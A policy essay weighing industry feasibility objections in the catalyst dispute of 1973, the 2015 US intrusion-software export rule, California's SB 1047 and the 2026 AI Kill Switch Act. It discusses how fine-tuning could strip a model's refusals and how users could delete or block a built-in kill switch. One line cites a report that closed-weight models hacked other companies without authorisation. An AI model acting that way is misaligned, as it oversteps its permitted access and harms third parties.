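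Several of the carmakers' supporting claims proved weak when examined. Chrysler reported that up to 40% of catalysts had failed in its tests, but companies had often counted any physical damage as a failure. When EPA staff compared five of Ford's melted or cracked catalysts with fourteen undamaged ones, they found no statistically significant difference in performance. One badly melted Chrysler catalyst still removed 70% of hydrocarbons and 90% of carbon monoxide. Chrysler also predicted that making unleaded petrol would add four cents to the price per gallon, but a consultants' study that Ruckelshaus found better documented put the extra production cost at under a quarter of a cent.

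Chrysler seems to have been truly unable to comply, but this was partly due to its own decisions. Per dollar of sales, it had spent about a third as much on emission control as Ford and GM. In September 1972 it had committed to a catalyst supplier whose product it had never tried in a vehicle, though another supplier's catalysts had performed best in its tests. Ruckelshaus concluded that price was a dominant reason for the choice, which saved about $5 a car. He knew this because the EPA had subpoenaed six volumes of company documents, including the minutes of Chrysler's emissions committee. He accepted "with serious reservations" that the company had acted in good faith, largely because a finding of bad faith could have forced it to close.

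A rule can therefore be feasible even if one company truly can't meet it. If a regulator asks only whether Chrysler can comply, Chrysler will honestly answer no, and relaxing the rule for that reason will reward Chrysler for having invested too little.

### What they got right

GM's best argument was that unforeseen production problems were very likely. American companies expected to sell at least ten million cars in the 1975 model year, and nobody had mass-produced catalysts of this kind. To be ready in time, carmakers had skipped the usual practice of introducing a new part on a few models first.

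Ruckelshaus wrote that he might have discounted this warning if it had come only from carmakers, who had an obvious interest in sounding pessimistic. But two companies that hoped to sell catalysts or their components gave the same warning, one of them in the strongest terms. The other four suppliers were more optimistic about their own factories, but none disputed that the process as a whole might run into trouble. He gave the suppliers' testimony weight because it went against their own interest, since a year's delay would have meant lost sales.

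He granted the suspension but set interim limits that were strict enough in California to require catalysts on every new passenger car sold there. California accounted for about a tenth of national sales, so each company would have to learn to mass-produce catalysts, but a production failure would affect only a small part of its output.

| Limits in grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
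|---|---|---|
| Car with no emission controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| 1974 federal limits | 3.0 | 28 |
| 1975 interim limits, most of the country | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1975 interim limits, California | 0.9 | 9 |
| Limits that Congress had set for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

Meanwhile, Honda had met Congress's limits without a catalyst. Its CVCC engine ignited a small pocket of fuel-rich mixture, which then lit a much leaner mixture in the main chamber and produced less pollution. Every Honda the EPA tested met the 1975 limits "with ease", according to the ruling printed by the Senate Committee on Public Works. Honda also reported converting a Chevrolet Vega, a small GM car, which then met the limits and used less fuel.

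Honda's results refuted the claim that no technology could meet the limits, but they didn't prove that Detroit could meet them in 1975. Ruckelshaus estimated that other manufacturers would need considerably more than five years to convert their factories, and there was still little evidence on larger cars. But he thought large numbers of 1975 cars could probably have complied if the American companies had begun work on engines like Honda's in early 1971, though he conceded that he had the benefit of hindsight.

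Carmakers fitted catalytic converters to most 1975 models, well beyond California, and Honda sold its CVCC Civic in the United States that year. But Congress and the EPA postponed the full limits several more times. The hydrocarbon limit took effect with 1980 models and the carbon monoxide limit with 1981 models. An oil shortage and a new worry about sulphuric acid from converters also contributed to the delays, so the delays don't show that the companies needed all that time. The carmakers were right that they needed more than the original four years to change the whole fleet, but wrong about how well catalysts worked and how much trouble they would cause drivers.

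### The rule on intrusion software

The second dispute began with an attempt to restrict the trade in spyware. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of governments that coordinate their export controls on weapons and goods with military uses. In 2013 its members agreed to require licences for exports connected with "intrusion software". Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* explains that they chiefly meant the tools police and intelligence agencies use to break into phones and computers. Each government then had to write the agreement into its own law.

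In May 2015 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) proposed its version. Exporters would need a licence for systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. They would also need one for "technology", meaning the technical know-how required to develop intrusion software. According to The Government Contractor, a legal newsletter, the requirement would apply to exports to every country except Canada, with almost no licence exceptions.

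The problem was the definition of intrusion software. It covered software designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and then either take or alter data or make a program run instructions from outside. This accurately describes spyware, but it also describes the small demonstration programs, called exploits, that security researchers write every day.

Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's web browser. To prove the flaw is serious, she writes a program that gets past the browser's protections and opens the computer's calculator. Her program fits the definition even though it does no damage. When she emails the German company to explain how the program works, she is arguably exporting technology for developing intrusion software. She might have to wait for a licence, while criminals who had found the same flaw could use it without waiting.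 American export law can also treat a conversation with a foreign colleague in the same office as an export, so members of a multinational company's security team could need licences to talk to each other.

### What the security experts wrote

Google published its objections in July 2015 in a post by Neil Martin, an export compliance lawyer, and Tim Willis, who worked on security for its Chrome browser. Unlike the policy staff who signed the letters on SB 1047, Willis worked in the field the rule would affect. They called the proposal "dangerously broad and vague" and "not feasible", as iTnews' *Google joins chorus against infosec export controls proposal* reported. They estimated that Google would need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of export licences. Emails, instant messages and bug-tracking systems could all require them, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google critical of proposed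 security tool export controls*.

This was a claim about legal expense and delay, since a company can apply for 10,000 licences if it has enough lawyers and can tolerate the wait. Nobody outside Google could check the number, but outsiders could assess the specific changes that Martin and Willis requested in the post. They wanted a standing exception for anyone who reports a flaw to the manufacturer so that it can fix the flaw. They also asked for a simple flowchart showing when a licence was necessary, and urged governments to correct the international text itself at their December meeting (Google, 2015).

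People with different interests found the same fault in the proposal. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the department that its wording was too broad and ambiguous, and that its published answers to common questions had fixed neither problem. He disclosed strong ties to industry, so he wasn't wholly independent. EFF, a digital rights group that often opposes large technology companies, compared the proposal with Britain's rules under the same agreement. The British rules were not intended to control exploits themselves or affect the reporting of flaws, but a reader could interpret the American rules as doing both. This comparison was especially useful because a regulator without technical training could check it by reading the two documents.

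Privacy International's criticism is perhaps the most persuasive. The group campaigns against government surveillance and had good reason to want spyware controlled, yet it warned that the American text lacked strong and clear protections for security research.

*Wassenaar Comments* (2015), by the founder of the small security hardware firm Great Scott Gadgets, mostly endorsed what Google, Bratus and two other experts had written. His own greatest concern was the rule's lack of clarity. According to SecurityWeek, the export lawyer Robert Clifton Burns had already noticed that the department had copied Wassenaar's overbroad definition without clarifying its scope.

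The department never put the 2015 proposal into force. It said within weeks that it would write a new version, and in 2016 the United States asked the other Wassenaar governments to renegotiate. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber attack. The department issued a narrower rule in October 2021, which took effect the following March. The rule kept controls on intrusion tools but added a licence exception that allows most exports to most countries, with tighter conditions for certain governments.

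A regulator can withdraw a rule because an industry is powerful, so the withdrawal alone doesn't show that Google was right. The renegotiation is better evidence, because dozens of governments, most with no reason to favour an American company, agreed that the text needed an exemption for reporting flaws. The experts' prediction that the original rule would make computer users less safe remains untested. They were right that it covered ordinary research, and governments eventually fixed this without dropping controls on spyware.

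### How often forecasts of cost are too high

Two cases can't show how often companies exaggerate, but economists have compared forecast costs with actual costs for larger numbers of rules. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) examined 25 environmental and workplace safety rules for which someone had later assessed the actual costs. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 of the rules and too low for 6. In the journal version, which covered 28 rules, it was too high for 14 and too low for 3.

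It would be unwise for a regulator to cut every cost forecast by a standard amount, given why past forecasts were wrong. Total costs often came in low because the rule reduced pollution less than forecast. Suppose an agency expects a rule to remove 1,000 tonnes of a pollutant at $500 a tonne, for a total of $500,000. If companies remove only 600 tonnes at that price, they spend $300,000. The forecast of the total was much too high even though the estimate of $500 a tonne was right, and the public got 40% less benefit than expected.

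Harrington and colleagues attribute these errors in quantity to incomplete compliance and to the difficulty of knowing what would have happened without the rule. When forecasters overestimated the cost per unit, they often seem not to have anticipated an innovation, especially when the rule gave companies a financial incentive and let them choose how to respond.

The sample also includes only rules that someone has gone back to study, and these may not be typical. The forecasts came mainly from government agencies, which often rely on company data but have less reason than companies to exaggerate. The counts therefore provide little direct evidence of how far an industry's own figures tend to be off.

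Most later surveys have also found that forecasts exceeded actual costs more often than not, although the surveys compare very different industries, countries and periods. But a 2005 review of 47 federal rules by the White House's Office of Management and Budget found that agencies had overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs more often than they had underestimated it.

Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) makes a similar point about the EPA's reappraisal of its rule on mercury from power plants. When an industry changes for unrelated reasons, some of the benefits a regulator expected from a rule may occur anyway. The article recommends letting companies choose how to comply and including a provision for relief if costs turn out far higher than expected. The Clean Air Act's one-year suspension was such a provision, and it let Congress keep a strict target without knowing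 in 1970 who was right about catalysts.

### Why the two disputes ended differently

The claim about intrusion software concerned the wording of a rule and the daily work of researchers. Anyone could compare the rule's definition with a typical bug report and see that it covered the report. The carmakers were forecasting what engineers could achieve in a few years, and most of the relevant data came from companies that wanted a delay. The Academy gave regulators an independent opinion, but it relied partly on the same test results, and its view changed between 1972 and 1973 as those results improved.

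The disputes also differed in who agreed with the companies. In 2015 the companies' critics and even a supporter of spyware controls agreed with Google about the wording. In 1973 every carmaker told the EPA that catalysts were not yet good enough, but all of them stood to gain from more time, so their agreement added little to what any one of them had said. Honda was just as self-interested, since it had an engine to sell, but it differed from the others in having given the EPA cars to test.

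## California's SB 1047: certifying a model as safe before training it

The first version of SB 1047 required developers to judge how dangerous a model might be before training it, whereas American carmakers had test cars to show the EPA in 1972. Business groups and some developers objected that the requirement was unworkable, and legislators rewrote it several times between February and August 2024. Whether an objection was right therefore depends partly on which version of the bill it concerned.

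### What the early text required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the bill as Wiener introduced it on 7 February, relied on the concept of a "hazardous capability". A model had one if someone could use it to bring about any of the following, and if doing so would be significantly harder without such a model:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
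- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human;
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts modified the model to demonstrate it. They could fine-tune the model, remove its safeguards, give it tools or combine it with other software. Suppose a model refuses all questions about making a virus more contagious, but a biologist can remove the refusals with some extra training. If the model's answers then make a mass-casualty weapon significantly easier to build, the original model had a hazardous capability under the bill.

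Before training a model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". It could do so only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and later modifications. A developer that made the determination had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury.

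A developer could make the determination if the planned model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. This option did not help a company trying to build the most capable model in the world.

But the bill still let that company train its model under conditions that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) described in its analysis for a hearing on 2 April. A developer who couldn't make the determination had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, follow official guidance and write an SSP that included its testing procedures. It could then start training unless an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. After training, it had to test the model and could try again to make the determination. If it still couldn't, it could release the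 model with reasonable safeguards, again unless an unreasonable risk remained. The determination therefore exempted developers from heavier duties, although its name made it sound like a licence to train.

### From excluding a danger to taking reasonable care

Successive texts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) show how the duty changed.

| Version | What a developer had to do |
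|---|---|
| 7 February | Decide before training whether it can "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, and adopt safeguards if it can't |
| 16 April | The same test, but now optional, with a "limited duty exemption" for a model that passes |
| 5 June | To earn the exemption, "provide reasonable assurance" that the model does not have a hazardous capability |
| Committee amendments, 18 June | No exemption. Every SSP must give reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and identify sufficient tests before training |
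| Final text, August | Take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk, and record specific tests before release |

In the 5 June version of the bill, the California Legislature specified that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. Two weeks later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) made a larger change by removing the exemption, which shifted the bill's main focus from a model's capabilities to the risk it posed. In the virus example, a developer might keep the weights secure, monitor its users and block dangerous requests. The model would still have the capability, but the risk might be low enough for release.

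Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained the move to reasonable care in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by noting that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm. Unlike assurance, which concerns the result, reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct. A developer who did what a reasonable person would have done in its position would have met the duty, even if the model later turned out to be dangerous. Under the text that the California Legislature passed at the end of August, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's SSP, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies.

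### Certifying against every later modification

In March, a coalition of business groups led by the state's Chamber of Commerce criticized an early version of the bill. It argued that no developer could certify that a model would be free of every possible hazard even if someone removed all its protections.

The limits of testing support much of this argument. Suppose a developer tests 300 modifications, chosen at random from all those attackers might try, and none brings out a hazardous capability. If 1% of possible modifications worked, the chance that all 300 would fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 1% work. But if the true figure is 0.5%, attackers who try 1,000 modifications will find about five that work. The developer also can't sample methods that nobody has invented yet.

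However, the coalition exaggerated what the bill required. A developer only had to "reasonably" exclude the possibility, not rule it out completely, and one that couldn't do so could take the other route. Infeasibility was therefore a strong objection to the determination for a frontier model, but a weak one to the bill as a whole.

The coalition also claimed that the bill required developers to certify a model as safe before training it, even though they had to train it before they could test it. If true, this would have stopped frontier training altogether. The claim was wrong, because the provision on safeguards expressly dealt with training an uncertified model. A legislator could have found the mistake by reading the next subsection, without any knowledge of AI. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) attributes some of the wider dispute to possible misrepresentations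 of the text, while accepting that people also had different philosophies of regulation.

By May the coalition had a better argument about wording, that the optional "limited duty exemption" was mostly the old determination under a new name. The definition was indeed almost identical, and a developer who didn't qualify still had to adopt the safeguards.

Legislators had removed the determination, the exemption and the phrase "reasonable assurance" from Wiener's bill by 6 September, when the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) requested a veto. The Chamber still accused the bill of "demanding unrealistic guarantees". The bill did still ban releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and a cautious company might fear how a court would interpret that. But it required developers only to take reasonable care, which is less than a guarantee. The Chamber repeated its complaint after legislators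 had changed the wording that had prompted it, which suggests that it would have objected to almost any version.

### Meta and the missing benchmarks

Meta wrote to Wiener in late June, after the committee had removed the exemption. According to the Washington Examiner, the company argued that lawmakers "fundamentally misunderstand" the technology. Rob Sherman complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and wrote that companies and governments were still working out which benchmarks to use.

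He had good support on the narrow point about benchmarks. Representative Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, told Wiener on 7 August that standardised evaluations for confirming such dangers did not yet exist. In her letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, she described the science of AI safety as "still in its infancy". Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) repeated the point to the Speaker of the Assembly on 19 August, after the final round of major amendments, and called standards, benchmarks and evaluations "significantly underdeveloped".

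Their agreement supports Meta's claim more than another company's would, because they had consulted the committee's Democratic staff, which included scientists and engineers. Their view wasn't fully independent, since the staff also talked to industry and both members worried about California's technology economy. Lofgren also wrote, mistakenly, that the bill required companies to adhere to guidance that nobody had yet written. The February text did require this, but by July developers only had to "consider" such guidance, according to Anthropic's letter that month.

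Developers could test models despite the lack of benchmarks. A developer can ask one group of biologists to plan part of a dangerous experiment with the model's help, ask another group to do so without it, and compare the results. The study would address whether the model made the harm significantly easier to cause, which was the question in the original bill, though it wouldn't produce a score comparable across companies. The June amendments left developers to identify suitable tests in their own SSPs.

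Several companies had already published plans for this sort of testing. Anthropic listed its own Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and a policy from the start-up Magic. It described them as ways to assess whether each generation of models could cause catastrophic harm. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, had committed to publish such frameworks.

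It's hard to see how lawmakers had fundamentally misunderstood AI by requiring something so close to what Meta had promised a month earlier. Meta could still consistently support a voluntary promise and oppose a legal duty, because a duty carries penalties. The Assembly committee noted that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement", but a published framework doesn't prove that a company follows it or that its tests work.

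Sherman's better argument was about legal uncertainty. A developer had to identify tests sufficient for reasonable assurance, but there was no accepted standard for how much testing was enough. A court might decide years later that the developer should have done more. The August amendments partly addressed this problem by letting a court compare a developer's precautions with those of its competitors.

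### What Anthropic wanted to change about testing

In its July letter, Anthropic made narrower claims that were easier to assess. The bill's text at the time required developers to describe their tests before training, in enough detail for others to repeat them. Anthropic cited the length of training runs and pointed out that companies were still learning quickly how to write and apply such plans, which it compared to wet clay. A test that looks demanding in January may be too easy for the model finished in June, and researchers may have found better ways to bring out the model's abilities by then.

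Calvin conceded the point in his overview of the amendments, writing that testing can be iterative and that "it might not be possible to specify tests upfront". He represented a sponsor of the bill, so the concession went against his side's earlier position. The bill's supporters also wanted Anthropic to drop its opposition and may have accepted changes for that reason, so the concession isn't conclusive. But the reason he gave was technical, and it matched what Anthropic had said from experience.

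Anthropic was right about the timing, and correcting it weakened the bill very little because legislators could keep the duty to test. In the final text, a developer still had to describe a testing procedure before training, but it recorded the specific tests and results later, before release. The records still had to be detailed enough for others to repeat the tests.

Anthropic's complaint about a "catch-22" for outside testers also led to a change. The February text had restricted only commercial, public or widespread use, but the Assembly committee's June analysis described a duty to assess a model before "using" it at all. Giving a model to outside testers is arguably using it, so a company might have had to assess the model before anyone outside could help with the assessment. Anthropic said only that the text "could be interpreted" this way. The final version resolved the ambiguity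 by exempting use exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation.

Unlike the coalition's claim of a trap, this objection holds up when checked against the bill. Both were framed as vicious circles, and a legislator tired of hearing such arguments might have dismissed them together.

### Unknown best practice and the case for deterrence

The most ambitious part of the July letter was a proposal to replace most pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties for breaking a safety rule when no harm has occurred. Anthropic proposed that:

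- developers above the bill's size threshold should have to publish an SSP but choose its contents themselves;
- before any catastrophe, the state should act mainly against companies that failed to publish or follow a plan, or that lied about it;
- after a catastrophe, a company should share liability if its SSP had fallen short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the harm.

Anthropic's technical premise was that nobody yet knew which measures would prevent a catastrophe. The company's difficulties in applying its own policy support this, as do Lofgren's letters. Anthropic added that developers were better placed to find out than a new state agency, which would have no direct experience of building frontier models. That is also plausible, although an agency can hire people who have such experience.

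These premises support rules that legislators can revise quickly. If an agency prescribed the wrong tests, every company would spend its effort on them, and a company with a better idea would have less reason to pursue it. When companies try different methods, they produce at least some evidence about which ones work.

But to conclude that the state should wait for harm before it enforces the content of a plan, Anthropic also had to assume that the threat of liability would make companies careful enough. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $100 billion of damage and the company responsible has $20 billion. A court can take no more than the $20 billion, so liability gives the company a reason to act as if the damage would be one-fifth as large. Anthropic thought its proposal should appeal to honest sceptics, who could ignore risks they didn't believe in "at their own peril", but if the sceptics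 were wrong, the public would bear most of the loss.

Ignorance about best practice would also make the courts' job harder. After a catastrophe, a judge would have to decide whether an SSP had fallen short of best practice at the time. If experts didn't know what that was, the judge would know what had gone wrong but would otherwise face much the same problem as the agency.

In the Clean Air Act, Congress could leave carmakers free to choose their engines because inspectors could measure tailpipe emissions. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe in a similar way, so a regulator who doesn't prescribe methods has few results to judge a company by until a disaster happens. This is the strongest reason to require at least some precautions in advance.

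Anthropic and the two members of Congress agreed that the science was immature but drew different conclusions. Lofgren and Eshoo thought this left the bill without a sound basis. By late August, Anthropic was arguing that it was a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, but also to push companies to invest in the science. Congress had reasoned similarly in 1970 when it set limits that carmakers couldn't yet meet. Someone who agrees with all of them about benchmarks still has to decide whether a legal duty would speed up research or lock in poor methods, and experience of training models doesn't settle that.

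Legislators accepted roughly half of the proposal. They dropped the planned Frontier Model Division and limited the main civil penalties on developers to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, so a model trained with $100 million of compute could bring a penalty of up to $10 million. But developers still had to take reasonable care, and the attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred. Calvin argued that an injunction would be hard to get, because existing California law required a threat of irreparable injury.

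### The letter of 21 August 2024

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom on the same day that OpenAI wrote to oppose the bill. Amodei, who signed Anthropic's letter, said that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain, and that it probably imposed a "feasible compliance burden for companies like ours".

This is close to a statement against interest, because Anthropic would have had to obey the law and risk its penalties, yet it told the person who could veto the bill that compliance was possible. The statement was also stronger than Anthropic's July description of its own policy as a reasonable burden, since a company can rewrite its own policy when it becomes inconvenient. Amodei listed parts of the bill that still worried him, including injunctions, the reporting deadline and the rules for auditors, but thought their burdens would probably be manageable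 if the state applied them judiciously.

Amodei's letter should still be discounted somewhat. The law might have cost Anthropic less than competitors without a safety framework, which is also a reason to discount July's report of a reasonable burden. Anthropic had also won many of the amendments it wanted, and supporting the amended bill would encourage legislators to listen next time. Finally, Amodei was writing about companies like Anthropic, which kept its weights private, so his letter is little evidence of what the bill would have cost Meta, which published its weights.

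Even discounted in this way, the letter undermines the claim that the final testing duty was infeasible. Anthropic had run such tests and had recently opposed the bill, so its acceptance is more useful evidence for a legislator than the Chamber's unchanged complaint. But it shows only that a well-resourced company could comply. The tests might still have missed a dangerous capability.

Amodei also wrote that a prescriptive framework, like those for aerospace or cars, might make more sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years. The start of that range was August 2026. In the same letter, he said serious misuse of AI might be possible in one to three years. If both forecasts were right, serious misuse could become possible before best practices were established well enough to write prescriptive rules.

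Developers now commonly report tests for dangerous capabilities in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. SB 1047 would have required this kind of assessment before release. Such an assessment still depends on the developer's judgment about where the threshold lies.

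Some measurements have already reached their limit. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and at least one model had already reached that point. This estimate concerns general ability and is not a test for weapons, but it shows how quickly a good test can become too easy. Amodei's forecast therefore looks partly right so far. A legislature could now require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and report the results, since many already do, but it would often have to replace any specific tests it wrote into the law.

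## SB 1047: shutting down open models and setting size thresholds

While Anthropic negotiated over testing, start-up investors and companies that publish their models' weights focused on two other parts of SB 1047. They objected that a developer can't shut down copies of a model that others have downloaded. They also argued that the bill's size thresholds would catch small companies and were a poor guide to danger.

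### Why a developer can't recall published weights

A published model is a set of files. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. If Meta later found the model dangerous, it could delete its own copy, ask download sites to do the same and withdraw the licence, but copies already running elsewhere would keep running.

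A developer could try to build in an off switch, such as software that checks for approval from the company's server before the model answers. But whoever runs the model also controls that software and can delete the check. The developer could instead train the model to stop working when it receives a secret signal. That would be harder to remove, but a user could block the signal, and further fine-tuning might erase the response to it.

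The main technical argument in the AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* is that once someone has downloaded a model, "by design developers no longer have control" over it. The alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, is a group of companies, universities and researchers that promotes open AI. The statement reported that Llama 3 already had more than a million downloads, and that people had uploaded over 600 models derived from it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

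A legislator could have checked this objection with any university computer science department, since confirming it takes no inside knowledge. The objection also describes a real impossibility, because no amount of money would let Meta recall a million copies of its published weights. But it applies only to companies that choose to publish their weights. For them, a duty to shut down every copy would in practice have banned open-weight releases above the bill's threshold.

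People who accept that a published model can't be recalled can still disagree about the law. Publishers conclude that no law should demand a recall. Someone worried about misuse may conclude that developers should test a model especially carefully before publishing it, or not publish the most dangerous models at all. Which view is right depends on how much harm a published model could do and how much people gain from open weights.

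### How the duty narrowed

The alliance had good reason to worry about the bill's early wording. In the California Legislature's text of 8 April 2024, a full shutdown meant stopping a model and all its copies and derivatives on every device in the possession of "a person", defined to include any individual or company. Read literally, this covered a copy on a stranger's computer in another country.

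Wiener (2024), in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, told developers on 20 May that the shutdown duty applied only while a model remained in the original developer's possession. He added that his team had drafted it so that open-source developers could comply, and that it was therefore friendlier to them than to closed-source developers. That may well have been his intention, but the bill still contained the words "a person" that day. Until the California Legislature replaced those words on 5 June, the objectors' description of the text was more accurate than the sponsor's.

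| Version | What a full shutdown had to stop |
|---|---|
| 8 April | The model and all copies and derivatives, on devices held by "a person" |
| 5 June | The same, but only on devices held by the original developer or the operator of a large computing cluster, and not models obtained under a licence offered to everyone on fixed terms |
| Committee amendments, 18 June | Training, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer" |
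| 22 August and final text | Training, and all models and derivatives "controlled by a developer" |

The alliance had asked legislators to limit developers' obligations to cases where they have control. The amendments did almost exactly this for the shutdown duty, and the state lost nothing it could have enforced, because the part they removed was impossible to carry out. They left a gap in protection, since nobody could shut down a dangerous model after its developer had published it, and the bill's other duties had to make up for that. The final version still required a developer's testing procedure to address the risks of derivatives and later modifications.

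### What Andreessen Horowitz wrote in August

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August, more than six weeks after the committee amendments. Wiener had told the firm in July that the shutdown duty applied only to models within the developer's control. Jaikumar Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, replied that this was inaccurate. He read the duty as applying to every covered model (one above the bill's size thresholds), "whether in the control of the developer or not", and the control limit as applying only to derivatives.

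He was right that the drafting was uneven. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for the June hearing, places the phrase "controlled by a developer" after "derivatives" but not after "a covered model". The European Audiovisual Observatory, which had no obvious stake in the bill, summarised the definition the same way.

But the same analysis defined a derivative to include "an unmodified copy of a covered model". A copy of Llama that a stranger downloads is unmodified, so it counted as a derivative, and Meta had to be able to shut it down only if Meta controlled it. On its own, "a covered model" then most naturally meant the developer's original. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also wrote that developers only had to be able to shut down models "they themselves control", and that the models people downloaded would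 not contain a permanent kill switch. Ramaswamy had found a real flaw in the wording, but his conclusion ignored a definition a few lines away, even though he had quoted another part of it earlier in his letter.

Ramaswamy also claimed that all models would need a kill switch, because it was "impractical to know" before training whether the bill would cover a model. But coverage depended on the amount of computing power and its cost, and a company that rents tens of thousands of chips for several months has to plan both. The objection would have been stronger in the spring, when the bill also covered models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, because a developer can't be sure of performance in advance. Legislators had deleted that clause on 5 June.

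He warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch, much like a backdoor in encryption. The risk would be serious if the switch were built into a downloaded model, since an attacker who discovered the signal could disable every copy, but the bill didn't require this. A company that hosts its own model can already shut it down by stopping its servers, and someone who broke into its systems could do the same with or without SB 1047.

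Finally, Ramaswamy wrote that the bill contained no specific protections for open-source models. But the limit on derivatives, which he had described on the previous page, mattered most to companies that publish weights, even though it wasn't labelled as an open-source protection.

By 22 August the California Legislature had added "controlled by a developer" after "a covered model", which removed any doubt that the shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled. Opponents still objected to the requirement, but they no longer claimed that developers would have to shut down copies beyond their reach. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, issued after the August amendments, a coalition of business groups argued instead that the shutdown requirement and the checks on cloud customers would violate customers' privacy and security and drive them away from American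 cloud providers. In its objection to the checks, the coalition quoted wording about people who intended to "deploy" a covered model, although the bill's official summary by then referred only to training one.

How a legislator should treat the objection depends on when it was made. In April it was about a requirement that nobody could meet, and she would have been wrong to ignore it because of who made it. In early August it was about an untidy phrase that she could fix in four words. After that it was no longer a claim about infeasibility, though the people making it opposed the bill as strongly as before. By late August she would have been equally wrong to assume that it still applied because it had once been sound.

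### A kill switch for hosted models

The issue returned in the U.S. House when Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on 23 July 2026. The bill would have the Department of Homeland Security write rules requiring certain companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. After a serious incident, the department could order a company to take any of these steps, with a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying the order.

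A company would be covered only if it:

- operates an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing power, or a product that incorporates one;
- offers the system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or "other similar mechanism";
- earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

These conditions mostly describe companies that run models on their own or rented servers. A company that only publishes weights for download probably doesn't meet them, though the phrase "other similar mechanism" leaves some doubt.

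The U.S. Congress bill is less clear about a company that publishes a model's weights and also sells access to the same model. The company would need the ability to "shut down such technology", and because the bill lacks California's phrase "controlled by a developer", a literal reading could again extend this duty to downloaded copies. The department could solve the problem by regulation, since it must consider how companies make their weights available when it updates the bill's definitions. But California's legislators have already found wording that works, so Congress could simply copy it.

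A recent case is evidence that companies can shut down hosted models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all customers. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

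The episode also supports one of Ramaswamy's better arguments. He had warned that start-ups could suddenly lose a model they relied on if the state ordered its developer to shut it down. In June a federal order had much the same effect on Anthropic's customers for more than two weeks, without any kill-switch law. A complete shutdown is technically easy, but it affects every user, and Anthropic found a selective one harder. Lieu and Moran's bill partly addresses this by having the department consider milder measures first, such as slowing a model down or moving essential operations to an earlier version.

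Lieu's main stated reason for the AI Kill Switch bill concerns closed models. *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) refers to "advanced closed-weight models" that had already hacked other companies without authorisation. As Tom's Hardware pointed out, the bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, so it may not cover similar events in future. The bill was still in committee at the end of August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*.

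### Who signed the open-weights letter

The same month, about 25 companies, investors and foundations urged lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas" in an open letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans* lists Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Dell and Palantir among the signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. Officials in Washington were then considering how to respond to powerful Chinese open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

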